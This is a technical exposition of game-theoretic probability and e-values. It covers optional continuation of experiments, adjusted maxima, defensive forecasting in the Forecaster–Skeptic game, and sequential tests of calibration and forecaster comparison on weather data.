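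Suppose a scientist tests whether a coin is fair against the alternative that it lands heads 60% of the time. Ramdas and Wang calculate that an ordinary test with error rates of about 5% in both directions needs 280 tosses and rejects if at least 154 are heads. She gets 153. If she committed to the ordinary test, she has used up her 5% allowance and can't simply add more tosses. If she bet on the alternative instead, she has 0.64 of the one unit she started with and can keep betting. She now thinks that 60% was too ambitious and bets the 0.64 on a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. If the next 400 tosses give 228 heads, the second bet multiplies her money by about 36.9, and her overall e-value is 23.7.

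This is legitimate on the following conditions:

- She must choose each bet before seeing the data it concerns, and its expected value under the null hypothesis must be at most 1 given everything she knows by then, including whatever persuaded her to continue.
- She can stake only what is left from earlier bets. The second experiment alone yields 36.9, but she can't report that figure and forget the first.
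- Once she has decided to run an experiment, its result counts, however disappointing.
- She must have summarised the first experiment as an e-value from the outset. She can't run an ordinary test, fail to reject, and then switch to betting.

An e-value of 0 would wipe out all the capital earned before it, so Ramdas and Wang suggest keeping some in reserve. If a researcher stakes half of her capital on each experiment, a new e-value E multiplies her capital by (1 + E)/2, so she can lose at most half of it in any one experiment.

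Researchers sometimes cite Ville's inequality to justify continuing in this way. Shafer admits he has done so himself, but he now calls it careless. A theorem about a test martingale assumes a strategy specified in advance, and a scientist who invents her second experiment after seeing the first has no such strategy. Applying the theorem to her would require imagining a probability distribution that also covers every other experiment she might have invented if the first had turned out differently. Shafer would rather rely directly on his principle that a large final capital discredits the forecasts, which applies even without a plan.

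Ramdas and Wang stay within standard probability theory. They count the scientist's personal judgement as part of the available information, and they prove that she can switch to a newly designed series of bets at any stopping time and still have an e-value whenever she stops betting. The arithmetic is the same in both accounts, and in both someone has to argue that the null hypothesis still gives the right probabilities for the new experiment, whatever led the scientist to run it.

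### When capital falls

The bettor lost four-fifths of her capital when the tenth toss came up heads. Such losses are normal and can be far larger. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) gives an example in which the data start to behave differently partway through. The capital climbs above 10²⁰ and then shrinks back towards 0, so a researcher who stops too late is left with almost none of the once overwhelming evidence.

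She can't claim the highest capital she reached, because Shafer's rule is that a bettor who kept betting and lost the money doesn't have it. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin until the first head, then reports only the tosses up to his highest capital, leaving out the head. If nine tails came first, readers see nine tails and a capital of 198.36, just as if he had actually stopped there. This has the same effect as the assistant's foresight, and with a fair coin his reported capital would again average 5. If he keeps betting after heads and reports the maximum, its expected value grows without limit as the record gets longer.

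But the maximum isn't worthless, because Ville's inequality limits how often it can be large. Under the null hypothesis it reaches x with probability at most 1/x. In the worst case this probability is exactly 1/x for every x ≥ 1, and the maximum then has density 1/x². So if A is an increasing, nonnegative function with

∫₁^∞ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1,

the expected value of A(maximum) is at most 1. Such a function is called an adjuster. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) credits the idea to papers published in 2011 by Dawid, Shafer and their co-authors. One of these, *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009), shows that the integral condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the function is to work for every test martingale.

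A simple adjuster is A(x) = √x − 1. It turns the maximum of 198.36 into 13.08, which is a valid e-value. The experimenter may report this adjusted maximum without misleading anyone, provided he chose the adjuster before seeing the data. This holds however he chose when to stop, so the adjusted maximum remains valid even if the assistant who sees the next toss or the colleague who sees the full data chooses when to stop.

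In Shafer's example, the adjustment would leave the bettor with less than the 39.67 that remains after the head. It would help only after a much steeper fall. Other adjusters keep more of a very large maximum. The function (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)² roughly divides a large x by the square of its logarithm, so a peak of 10²⁰ becomes about 4.7 × 10¹⁶, compared with about 10¹⁰ under the square-root rule. *Testing exchangeability* recommends an adjustment with this squared-logarithmic reduction when researchers are unsure how closely their alternative matches reality.

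A bettor can also give up a fixed fraction of her capital in return for protection against losing most of her evidence, as *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability* (2010) describes. If she decides beforehand to average her current capital and the square-root adjustment, she reports (39.67 + 13.08)/2, or about 26.4, after the tenth toss. If she had carried on and lost everything without setting a new high, she could still have reported about 6.5.

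### Anytime-valid p-values and tests that never accept

The maximum can also be used, without any adjustment, to produce a p-value. Define

p_t = 1/max(M_0, M_1, …, M_t).

By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p_t ever falls to u or below is at most u. So p_t is an anytime-valid p-value, meaning that a researcher can look at it whenever she likes and stop for any reason. After nine tails p_t is 1/198.36, or about 0.005, and it stays there after the head because it never rises. For comparison, the ordinary p-value for waiting at least ten tosses for the first head is 1/512, or about 0.002.

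As with any p-value, a researcher should not treat p_t = 0.005 as an e-value of 200, because nobody chose 0.005 as the significance level before seeing the data. Converting this p-value into an e-value with the square-root rule gives only 13.08, so the e-value of 39.67 is the stronger result here, even though its reciprocal is larger than the p-value.

For a yes-or-no decision at level α, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis the first time her capital reaches 1/α. At the 5% level, this threshold is 20. The bettor in Shafer's example rejects on the sixth toss, when her capital reaches 34.01, and later losses don't reverse the decision. This sequential test never accepts the null hypothesis. If her capital has stayed below 20, she has not yet rejected the hypothesis, and she may keep betting or stop.

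Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same running likelihood ratio but can also end in acceptance. In the version that Ramdas and Wang simulate, the researcher tests a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time. She rejects the fair coin if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.05. The lower threshold follows from Ville's inequality with the hypotheses exchanged. If the alternative is true, the reciprocal of the ratio is the capital of someone betting against the alternative, and it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. Their 10,000 simulations compare this test with the ordinary one that always uses 280 tosses:

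| True probability of heads | Average tosses in Wald's test | Wald's test rejects | Ordinary test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 137.7 | 4% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 234.5 | about half the time | about half the time |
| 0.60 | 139.3 | 96% | 95% |
| 0.65 | 76.1 | 100% | 100% |

When either of the two hypotheses is true, Wald's test needs about half as many tosses as the ordinary test, with error rates at least as good. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low can have a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis. A test that never accepts the hypothesis that the coin is fair loses part of this saving, because it has no rule for ending the experiment when that hypothesis is true.

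But acceptance depends heavily on the alternative. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is about equally far from both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio drifts up or down almost at random. Wald's test therefore declares this biased coin fair about half the time. A bettor with no acceptance threshold can respond to the same losing streak by switching to a bet on 55% and continuing with her remaining capital.

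## The game between Forecaster and Skeptic

A fixed distribution, such as a fair coin, sets the price of every bet in advance, but many forecasts come from no such distribution. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain each morning has not worked out what he would say next month after every possible run of weather. Game-theoretic probability can still test him, using a game with three players. Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality announces the outcomes. (Some papers call Forecaster Player I and Skeptic Player II.)

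### One round of play

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, write out the game for outcomes that are either 1 or 0, such as rain or no rain. Skeptic starts with capital K₀ = 1. Round n then goes as follows:

1. Reality announces a signal xₙ, which is any information that might help with the forecast, such as the air pressure that morning.
2. Forecaster announces pₙ, his probability that the outcome will be 1.
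3. Skeptic chooses a number of tickets, sₙ. A ticket costs pₙ and pays 1 if the outcome is 1. If sₙ is negative, she sells tickets instead of buying them.
4. Reality announces the outcome yₙ.
5. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Skeptic may never choose an sₙ that could take her capital below 0. If she has 1 euro and the forecast is 0.3, she can buy at most 3.33 tickets or sell at most 1.43. If she buys two tickets, she ends the round with 2.40 euros if it rains and 0.40 if it stays dry.

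The only requirement is that the players see each other's moves as they make them. Forecaster may use a statistical model, a neural network or his own judgement. Shafer imagines a Forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast the rainfall or the temperature at 10 a.m. A Skeptic who starts with 1 dollar, never risks more than she has accumulated, and has 1,000 dollars after a year or two has convincing evidence against him. The same person may play both Forecaster and Skeptic, or both Forecaster and Reality.

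Such a game has no overall probability distribution. The probability of a particular week of weather would be the product of seven daily forecasts, each made after seeing the previous days' weather. But Forecaster gives forecasts only for the sequence of days that actually unfolds, and he may not even know what he would have said on Thursday if Wednesday had been dry. Quantum mechanics similarly gives probabilities for the result of any measurement, but not for which measurement a physicist will choose. Shafer and Vovk handle this by splitting Forecaster into two players. Observer chooses the measurement, and Quantum Mechanics supplies the probabilities.

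### A theorem as a winning strategy

By the law of large numbers, the frequency of heads in a long run of tosses will probably be close to the probability of heads. "Probably" here refers to a distribution over whole sequences, which the game may not have. The game-theoretic version instead describes what Skeptic can achieve. In Shafer's example, the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and Skeptic wins if the final frequency of heads is within 0.1 of the average forecast or she finishes with at least 10 euros. Shafer states that she has a winning strategy, and the one below guarantees her 40 euros if the frequency is not within 0.1.

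Let Mₙ be the sum of the errors yᵢ − pᵢ over the first n rounds, and let Vₙ be the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, Vₙ is at most 250. Skeptic aims to hold, after every round,

Kₙ = 1 + (Mₙ² − Vₙ)/250.

Her capital is never negative, because Mₙ² is at least 0 and Vₙ/250 is at most 1. If the frequency of heads differs from the average forecast by 0.1 or more, the errors sum to at least 100 in absolute value, so Mₙ² is at least 10,000. Her final capital is then at least 1 + (10,000 − 250)/250 = 40.

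It remains to check that she can reach this capital by betting at Forecaster's prices. In round n, Mₙ² grows by 2Mₙ₋₁(yₙ − pₙ) + (yₙ − pₙ)², and Vₙ grows by pₙ(1 − pₙ). Because yₙ is either 0 or 1,

(yₙ − pₙ)² − pₙ(1 − pₙ) = (1 − 2pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ),

as one can confirm by trying both values. Her capital therefore has to change by

(2Mₙ₋₁ + 1 − 2pₙ)/250 × (yₙ − pₙ),

which is what she gains or loses by holding sₙ = (2Mₙ₋₁ + 1 − 2pₙ)/250 tickets. She knows this number before the outcome. If there have been 50 more heads than Forecaster's probabilities add up to, and he now says 0.3, she buys about 0.4 tickets. She is betting that he will go on erring in the same direction.

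This argument does not assume that anything is random. It holds even if Forecaster forecasts badly, Reality sees every move, or the two collude. If the forecasts do come from a probability distribution, the guarantee and Ville's inequality together imply that a miss of 0.1 or more has probability at most 1/40, the same bound that Chebyshev's inequality gives.

Skeptic can do far better than Chebyshev's bound with a strategy based on Hoeffding's inequality. She bets half her money that the forecasts are too low, using this half in each round to buy the payoff exp(0.4(y − p) − 0.02), which never costs more than 1. She bets the other half in the same way that the forecasts are too high. If the errors add up to 100 or more in either direction, one half of her money grows by a factor of at least e²⁰, and she finishes with more than 240 million euros.

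For a game without end, Vovk and colleagues use a simpler bet. In each round, the number of tickets Skeptic holds is ε times her current capital, for some small ε. Her capital is then the product of the factors 1 + ε(yᵢ − pᵢ). If it never exceeds some amount C, taking logarithms shows that the average error after n rounds is at most ln C/(εn) + ε, which falls towards ε. By dividing her starting capital among positive and negative values of ε ever closer to 0, she ensures that either the average error tends to 0 or her capital is unbounded. This is a form of the strong law of large numbers. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla (2009), in *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games*, review how to calculate probabilities and prove other theorems with games in place of measure theory.

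### Upper and lower probability

If Skeptic can turn 1 euro into 40 whenever some event happens, she can turn 1/40 of a euro into 1. The upper probability of an event is the least starting capital (strictly, the greatest lower bound) that she can turn into at least 1 if the event happens, without ever risking a negative balance. In the 1,000-round game, the upper probability that the frequency misses by 0.1 or more is thus at most 1/40, and the second strategy lowers this bound to less than 1 in 240 million. The lower probability of an event is 1 minus the upper probability that it does not happen.

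When Forecaster follows a known distribution P, upper and lower probability both equal ordinary probability. For example, if Skeptic starts with 1/4 and stakes everything on heads in each of two tosses of a fair coin, two heads will bring her capital to 1/2 and then 1. For any event E that is settled by a known round, she can start with P(E) and end with 1 if E happens. She can't start with less, because bets at fair prices never raise her expected capital, which has to end at P(E) or more. Upper and lower probability also equal ordinary probability for practically any event that depends on infinitely many rounds.

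Upper and lower probabilities can differ when Forecaster offers only some bets. Shafer and Vovk's *Probability and Finance* (2001) allows games with only a few prices, some valid only for buying or only for selling. Suppose Forecaster's only estimate is that 10 millimetres of rain will fall tomorrow, and Skeptic may buy or sell rainfall at that price. With 0.20 euros she can buy a payoff of 1/50 euro per millimetre, which brings at least 1 euro if 50 millimetres or more fall. The upper probability of such a downpour is therefore at most 0.2. It is exactly 0.2, because the estimate is consistent with a 20% chance of exactly 50 millimetres and an 80% chance of none. The lower probability is 0, because the estimate is also consistent with a certainty of 10 millimetres.

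*Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* explains why it makes sense to treat a payoff's upper expectation as a price. Someone who sells the payoff for that amount can cover what she owes, whatever happens, by betting the proceeds against Forecaster in the right way. *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) compares the game-theoretic definition with other ways of deriving long-run prices from the offers in each round, and concludes that they agree in practice.

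Some classical theorems need only these partial prices. Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2009), in *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability*, prove that if an event happens, its upper probability, recalculated after each round, tends to 1 unless Skeptic can become infinitely rich. The proof again constructs a strategy for Skeptic. Whenever the upper probability is below 1/2, she can put all her capital into a series of bets that will at least nearly double it if the event happens. She stops betting once her capital has grown that much, and starts again if the upper probability falls back below 1/2. If it keeps falling back and the event happens anyway, her capital grows without limit.

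### How Forecaster can defend himself

If Forecaster knows how Skeptic will respond to each possible forecast, he can pick the one that suits him best. Vovk and colleagues change the order of play to give him this knowledge. In each round, Skeptic first announces a function S(p), the number of tickets she will hold if the forecast is p. The function must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes her stake jump. Forecaster then chooses p.

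If Skeptic's strategy is continuous and Forecaster knows it before he forecasts, he can always stop her capital from growing. This method is called defensive forecasting. Let S(p) be the number of tickets she buys at price p, with a negative number meaning that she sells. If S(p) = 0 for some p, he announces that p, and she makes no bet. Otherwise, because S is continuous, it is either positive everywhere or negative everywhere. If it is positive, she buys at every price, so he announces 1, and her tickets can't pay more than they cost. If it is negative, she sells at every price, so he announces 0, and she receives nothing for tickets she may have to pay out on. In all three cases her gain, S(p)(y − p), is at most 0 whatever outcome y Reality chooses.

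The proof is three lines long, and its consequences are rather strange. The strategy for the 1,000-round game sets S(p) = (2M + 1 − 2p)/250, which is continuous in p and equals 0 when p = M + 1/2. Suppose Forecaster defends himself against it while the outcomes simply alternate:

| Round | Total error so far | Forecast | Outcome | Skeptic's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
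| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first round, Forecaster repeats the last outcome as a certainty, and here he is wrong every time. Yet his total error never exceeds 0.5, so after 1,000 rounds his average forecast is within 0.0005 of the frequency, and Skeptic still has 1 euro. A different Skeptic could ruin him in the second round, when he is giving away tickets on the outcome 0.

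A more demanding Skeptic tests calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he says 30%, and likewise for every other figure. To test this, she bets only when the forecast is close to some chosen value, with a stake that tapers off smoothly on both sides, and she spreads her capital over many such values. Vovk and colleagues simplify the resulting strategy to

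S(p) = Σ exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²) × (yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over past rounds and σ sets how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. For each candidate p, the sum adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving most weight to those near p. If forecasts of around 0.3 have mostly been too low, S(0.3) is positive. Forecaster looks for a p at which past errors cancel.

In a test on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, the defensive forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the running frequency of heads. The sequence then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly after the switch to zeros. After the switch to ones they rose, but slowed around 0.5, where the method had a long record of small errors.

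### Forecasting as bookkeeping

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, strip the method down further. They trace it to Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. When Forecaster adds a new error to the running total M, the square of the total becomes

M² + 2M(y − p) + (y − p)².

In Kolmogorov's proof, the middle term averages to 0 because under the true probabilities, past errors don't help predict the next one. A defensive forecaster doesn't know the true probabilities, but he can choose p so that the middle term is never positive. The square of the total then grows by at most 1 per round, so the average error after T rounds is at most 1/√T.

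The same argument works for many tests together. For any list of features that depend continuously on the forecast, and possibly also on the signal, Forecaster can keep the average of error times feature below a constant divided by √T for every feature. To find each forecast, he checks whether 1 or 0 works and, if neither does, searches for a root by repeatedly halving the interval. As far as these averages can show, the outcomes then look as if they were drawn at random using the announced probabilities. Perdomo and Recht stress that the outcomes need not be random, and that an adversary who sees each forecast may choose them.

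This is useful for making decisions. Suppose someone must choose an action each day and always takes the one that would be best if the forecast were correct. With suitable features, her total loss over T days exceeds that of the best single action, chosen in hindsight, by at most 2B√(2T), where B is the most that the outcome can change the loss from any action. But as Perdomo and Recht point out, this only makes the forecasts as good as that baseline. If every fixed action would have led to terrible losses, her choices may too.

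They warn about forecasts of a level that rainfall should stay below on 90% of days. A defensive forecaster who only has to get this percentage right can do so without looking at any rainfall data, by announcing an absurdly high level on about nine days in ten and an absurdly low one on the rest.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the method beyond yes-or-no outcomes. It produces whole distributions for outcomes with many categories, for numbers, and for lists of numbers, again with average errors that shrink like 1/√T. In one example, the algorithm forecasts rainfall in all 50 US states together. Each day's joint distribution contains only 51 possible rainfall patterns, which is unrealistic, but tests that examine only each state's mean and the covariance between each pair of states can't refute it. In another example, the algorithm matches the output of a hidden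 mechanism without recovering the mechanism. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) applies the framework to boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

### Passing tests without knowledge

Even before defensive forecasting, people suspected that a forecaster might pass a test while knowing nothing. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated, to any desired accuracy, on every sequence of outcomes. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) summarises this as saying that any sequence can be learned, though the forecaster may not have found any pattern in it.

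Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test on a finite record that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be very likely to pass. Sandroni treated the test as a contest between Forecaster and Reality. If Forecaster knew the random procedure Reality used to choose outcomes, he could announce the true probabilities and pass with probability at least, say, 95%. By the minimax theorem of game theory, he therefore has a single randomised method that passes with at least that probability whatever Reality does. He needs to know the test to use this method, but he doesn't need to know anything about the outcomes.

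Passing a test therefore shows that a forecaster avoided one set of errors, which may be all a user needs, but it doesn't by itself show that he understands what he is forecasting. Perdomo and Recht note that a forecaster who always says 1/2 is calibrated on any sequence with equally many ones and zeros, even if the sequence is easy to predict. Failing is more informative, especially if Skeptic used a continuous strategy that Forecaster knew about, because Forecaster could then have prevented the failure.

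Even if Skeptic keeps her test secret, Forecaster can defend himself against a weighted average of all the strategies he thinks she might use, so that the average never gains. But a single strategy in it can gain while others lose, and one with a weight of 1/1,000 could still multiply Skeptic's money by up to 1,000. His protection against any particular strategy is therefore weak if the list is long, and he has no protection against a strategy he left out.

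### Jumps and randomised forecasts

Skeptic can beat Forecaster if her stake can jump as the forecast changes. Philip Dawid described a Reality who announces 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No forecaster who announces definite probabilities can be calibrated against this Reality. If Skeptic stakes all her capital on 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and on 0 otherwise, she wins every round at even odds or better. Starting with 1 euro, she has at least 1,024 euros after ten rounds.

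Skeptic's stake switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, so it is not 0 at any forecast. If her bets must vary continuously with the forecast, she can't exploit the difference between 0.4999 and 0.5. Vovk and colleagues find that defensive forecasts against Dawid's Reality settle towards 0.5, where no observer with finite precision can detect the failure of calibration. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about measuring calibration. The usual measure puts every distinct forecast in its own bin, so a tiny change in the forecasts can change it drastically, while a smooth measure changes only slightly.

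Forecaster can cope with jumps in Skeptic's strategy by randomising his forecast, provided Reality chooses the outcome before seeing the result of the draw. Suppose he picks 0.499 or 0.501 with equal chance. Whichever outcome Reality chose, Skeptic bets on the wrong side half the time. She keeps a small advantage, because she pays only 0.499 for a ticket that wins half the time, but Forecaster can shrink it by moving the two forecasts closer together.

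Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves this in general. He credits the continuous result to Leonid Levin in 1976, and derives the randomised one by smoothing out Skeptic's jumps. Forecaster needs to randomise over no more forecasts than there are possible outcomes, and these forecasts can be as close together as he likes. To test that the draws are random, Forecaster may also bet against the random number generator. Vovk shows that Forecaster can keep his capital at or above Skeptic's, up to a factor as close to 1 as he likes. If Skeptic gets rich, Forecaster's winnings are therefore about as strong evidence against the generator as hers are against the forecasts.

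The forecasts must become ever more finely graded. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that if Forecaster fixes a smallest step between forecasts, he fails some test even though he randomises. In the example above, if the gap never shrank, Skeptic would have a small advantage in every round, which she could accumulate.

Randomising also reduces accuracy. Perdomo and Recht start from a smoothly calibrated forecast and round it at random to a nearby point on a grid. If the grid points are 0.05 apart, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. With the best grid, their bound on the total error at each grid point after T rounds grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for smooth tests. Ignoring constants, after a million rounds the bound is 10,000 with rounding and 1,000 for smooth tests.

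### Betting one forecaster against another

Skeptic can also base her bets on a rival forecaster's probabilities. Her bet is then the likelihood ratio of the rival's forecast to Forecaster's. If the two forecasts are equal, she gains nothing, whatever the outcome. Forecaster can therefore protect himself by copying the rival's forecast if he sees it before making his own.

If Forecaster has to announce his probability without seeing how his rival will bet, she can profit from knowing more than he does. Suppose the true chance of rain alternates between 90% and 10%, the rival knows this, and Forecaster always says 50%. He is calibrated, since it rains on half the days. But by betting against him, she typically multiplies her capital by about 1.44 a day, or by nearly 1,600 in 20 days. If he bet against her probabilities, he would be unlikely ever to win much, because they are correct.

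Copying also works against several rivals. Perdomo and Recht describe a defensive forecaster who hears the forecasts of N experts before each round and ensures that no expert who bets against him by likelihood ratio ever multiplies her capital by more than N. The forecaster needs no knowledge of his own, but he will forecast well only if at least one of the experts does.

Shafer uses such contests to describe data. He has all the distributions in a statistical model bet against one another and keeps the set that did best. He claims only that these distributions predicted the data better than the others did, not that any of them generated the data. The same contest can include weather models and neural networks, which need not define a probability distribution over whole sequences.

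## Testing, comparing and monitoring forecasters

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on days when it really rains half the time. Skeptic suspects this and bets on 50%. Each wet day multiplies her capital by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and each dry day by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The average logarithm of the two factors is her growth rate per day:

½ ln(0.5/0.3) + ½ ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087.

Her money multiplies by 100 when the logarithms add up to ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes roughly 53 days. Luck still matters a good deal, so her capital after 53 days will be between about 5 and 2,200 about two-thirds of the time.

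Smaller errors take much longer to expose. If the forecaster said 45% instead of 30% when the true probability was 50%, the growth rate would be 0.005, and a hundredfold gain would take about two and a half years of daily forecasts. Someone who gives one probability for each four-yearly election could say 30% instead of 50% every time for two centuries before Skeptic multiplied her money a hundredfold. Forecasts for many constituencies on the same night give Skeptic more to bet on, but she can't multiply the returns from separate bets, because the results are related. She needs the forecaster's joint distribution, or new forecasts as each result comes in.

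### Testing calibration

So far, calibration has meant that it rains about as often as the forecaster says it will. Many weather forecasts give a distribution instead of one probability, so calibration needs a broader definition. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with mean 10°C and standard deviation 2°C, and the temperature turns out to be 12°C. The forecast gave a probability of 0.84 for a temperature of 12°C or less. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT. A forecaster is probabilistically calibrated if his PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a tenth of them fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

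Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, bet on where the next PIT will fall. Any probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet, because its average over evenly spread PITs is 1. For example, f(z) = 2z turns a stake of 1 into 1.68 if the PIT is 0.84 but only 0.20 if the PIT is 0.1, so it is a bet that temperatures will tend to be higher than forecast. A density that is high at both ends is a bet that the forecast distributions are too narrow.

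Skeptic rarely knows in advance which error to look for, so Arnold and colleagues fit a density to the PITs seen so far and bet that the next one will follow it. They place no bets on the first ten outcomes. In each later round, they hold back a small, shrinking share of the capital so that they don't lose everything if the fitted density is 0 where the next PIT falls.

The hypothesis tested is that each PIT is uniformly distributed given the earlier PITs. Testing it requires no model of the weather, but it leaves out most of what Skeptic might know, so a forecaster can satisfy it with forecasts that are plainly wrong. In one example, the outcome is normal with a known mean and a standard deviation of 1. Each day the forecaster announces an equal mixture of this correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The upward and downward errors balance, so his PITs are exactly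 uniform. A Skeptic who used the direction of each shift could still make money, but she would be testing a stronger hypothesis than calibration.

When forecasts are made several days ahead, Skeptic has to wait to reinvest her money. If she bets today on the weather in three days, she can't use the proceeds tomorrow. Arnold and colleagues therefore divide her money into three parts. She bets the first part on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second on days 2, 5, 8, and the third on days 3, 6, 9. Each bet settles before she bets that part again, and her total is the average of the three. Since she bets each part only every third day, a hundredfold gain in the opening example would take roughly 160 days instead of 53.

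She also loses some freedom to stop. At any moment she has bets open on the next two days, and she may be able to predict from the latest weather how they will turn out. If she could stop and ignore the open bets whenever they looked bad, her expected capital could exceed 1 even against a calibrated forecaster. She must therefore wait for them to settle before she reports an e-value. Arnold and colleagues show that she can still reject calibration as soon as her capital crosses a threshold if she multiplies the usual threshold by e ln h for forecasts h days ahead, where h is at least 2. At the 5% level, the threshold rises from 20 to about 60 for three-day forecasts. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends the same correction for forecasts of several quantities at once.

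Arnold and colleagues tried their method on forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall at 22 German weather stations, one to three days ahead. The forecasts came from an ensemble of 50 runs of one weather model, each with slightly different starting conditions. The team corrected the ensemble's known errors using data up to 2008, then tested the corrected forecasts on about 1,900 later days per station. They used the first year only to learn the shape of the PITs.

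The next-day wind forecasts at Schwerin were biased throughout the period, but the final results didn't show it. The bias changed direction around the end of 2011, so the two errors cancelled in the histogram of all the PITs, which was almost flat. Skeptic's capital was above 10 million at the end of 2011, but after the change she was betting on an error that no longer occurred, and her capital fell to close to 0 by the end of the period.

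If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that capital ever reaches 10 million is at most 1 in 10 million, by Ville's inequality. The rejection therefore stands despite the later losses. Schwerin was a selected example, but correcting for all 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time only raises the bound to about 1 in 50,000.

The timing of the gains can also help a forecaster find the fault. On the island of Heligoland, the evidence against the next-day temperature forecasts grew mainly from January to June, when temperatures were often higher than forecast. The correction used separate settings for April to September and October to March, so it missed this pattern.

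### Comparing two forecasters

A calibrated forecaster can still be less useful than a rival whose forecasts are closer to 0 or 1. Statisticians compare the two with a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. For a forecast of rain, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster minimises his expected penalty by announcing the probability he believes.

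Suppose A forecasts a 30% chance of rain and B forecasts 50%. If it rains, A's penalty is 0.49 and B's is 0.25, so B does better by 0.24. If it stays dry, A's penalty is 0.09 and B's is 0.25, so A does better by 0.16. Their expected penalties are equal if the chance of rain is 40%, and A's is lower if the chance is below 40%.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, turn this difference into a bet against the hypothesis that A is expected to do at least as well as B. It pays

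1 + λ × (A's penalty − B's penalty)/0.16,

where 0.16 is the most by which A can beat B on this day and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of her capital that Skeptic puts at risk. The payoff can't be negative, and its expected value is at most 1 whenever the chance of rain is 40% or less. If Skeptic believes B's 50%, her best choice of λ is 1/6. Her capital then grows by a factor of 1.25 on wet days and shrinks by a factor of 0.83 on dry ones.

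If it rains on half the days, a hundredfold gain takes about 226 days, compared with 53 for the direct test of A's forecasts. This test takes longer because A may be wrong and still be no worse than B. Skeptic has to show that the chance of rain is above 40%, whereas the direct test only requires showing that it isn't 30%.

Multiplying these payoffs from day to day tests the hypothesis that A is never expected to do worse than B, given what is known when the forecasts are made. Henzi and Ziegel's test requires no assumptions about how the weather or the forecasts arise. But the hypothesis is very strong, so rejecting it shows only that B was better on some occasions. They recommend the test mainly for comparing a new method with an established benchmark, because a new method should at least sometimes be better than the benchmark.

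Choe and Ramdas (2021) give an example of a misleading rejection in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. Suppose forecaster B is expected to do slightly better than forecaster A every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. By betting only on Sundays, Skeptic can increase her capital without limit. She has correctly refuted the claim that A is never worse than B, but anyone choosing a single forecaster should still choose A.

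They test instead whether A has done no worse on average, meaning that the average of the expected differences up to each day has never favoured B. Skeptic can't test this simply by multiplying the returns from daily bets on B. If A was expected to do much better in the first week, the hypothesis can still hold even when he is expected to do worse on the eighth day. A bet on B that day could then be favourable to Skeptic.

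The solution is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops. Let Dᵢ be the amount by which B beats A in round i, and let dᵢ be its expected value given everything that came before. With Brier scores, Dᵢ lies between −1 and 1. For any positive λ, the process

Lₜ = exp(λ Σ(Dᵢ − dᵢ) − λ²t/2)

is a test supermartingale, by the inequality of Hoeffding mentioned earlier. Skeptic can't calculate it, because she doesn't know the expected differences dᵢ. But if the hypothesis is true, their sum is never above 0, so leaving them out can only make the result smaller:

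Eₜ = exp(λ ΣDᵢ − λ²t/2) ≤ Lₜ.

She can calculate Eₜ from the scores alone. Eₜ never exceeds Lₜ, so its expected value is at most 1 whenever she stops, under every distribution in the hypothesis. Choe and Ramdas mostly use a sharper version that replaces t with a running measure of how much the differences vary, and they average over many values of λ.

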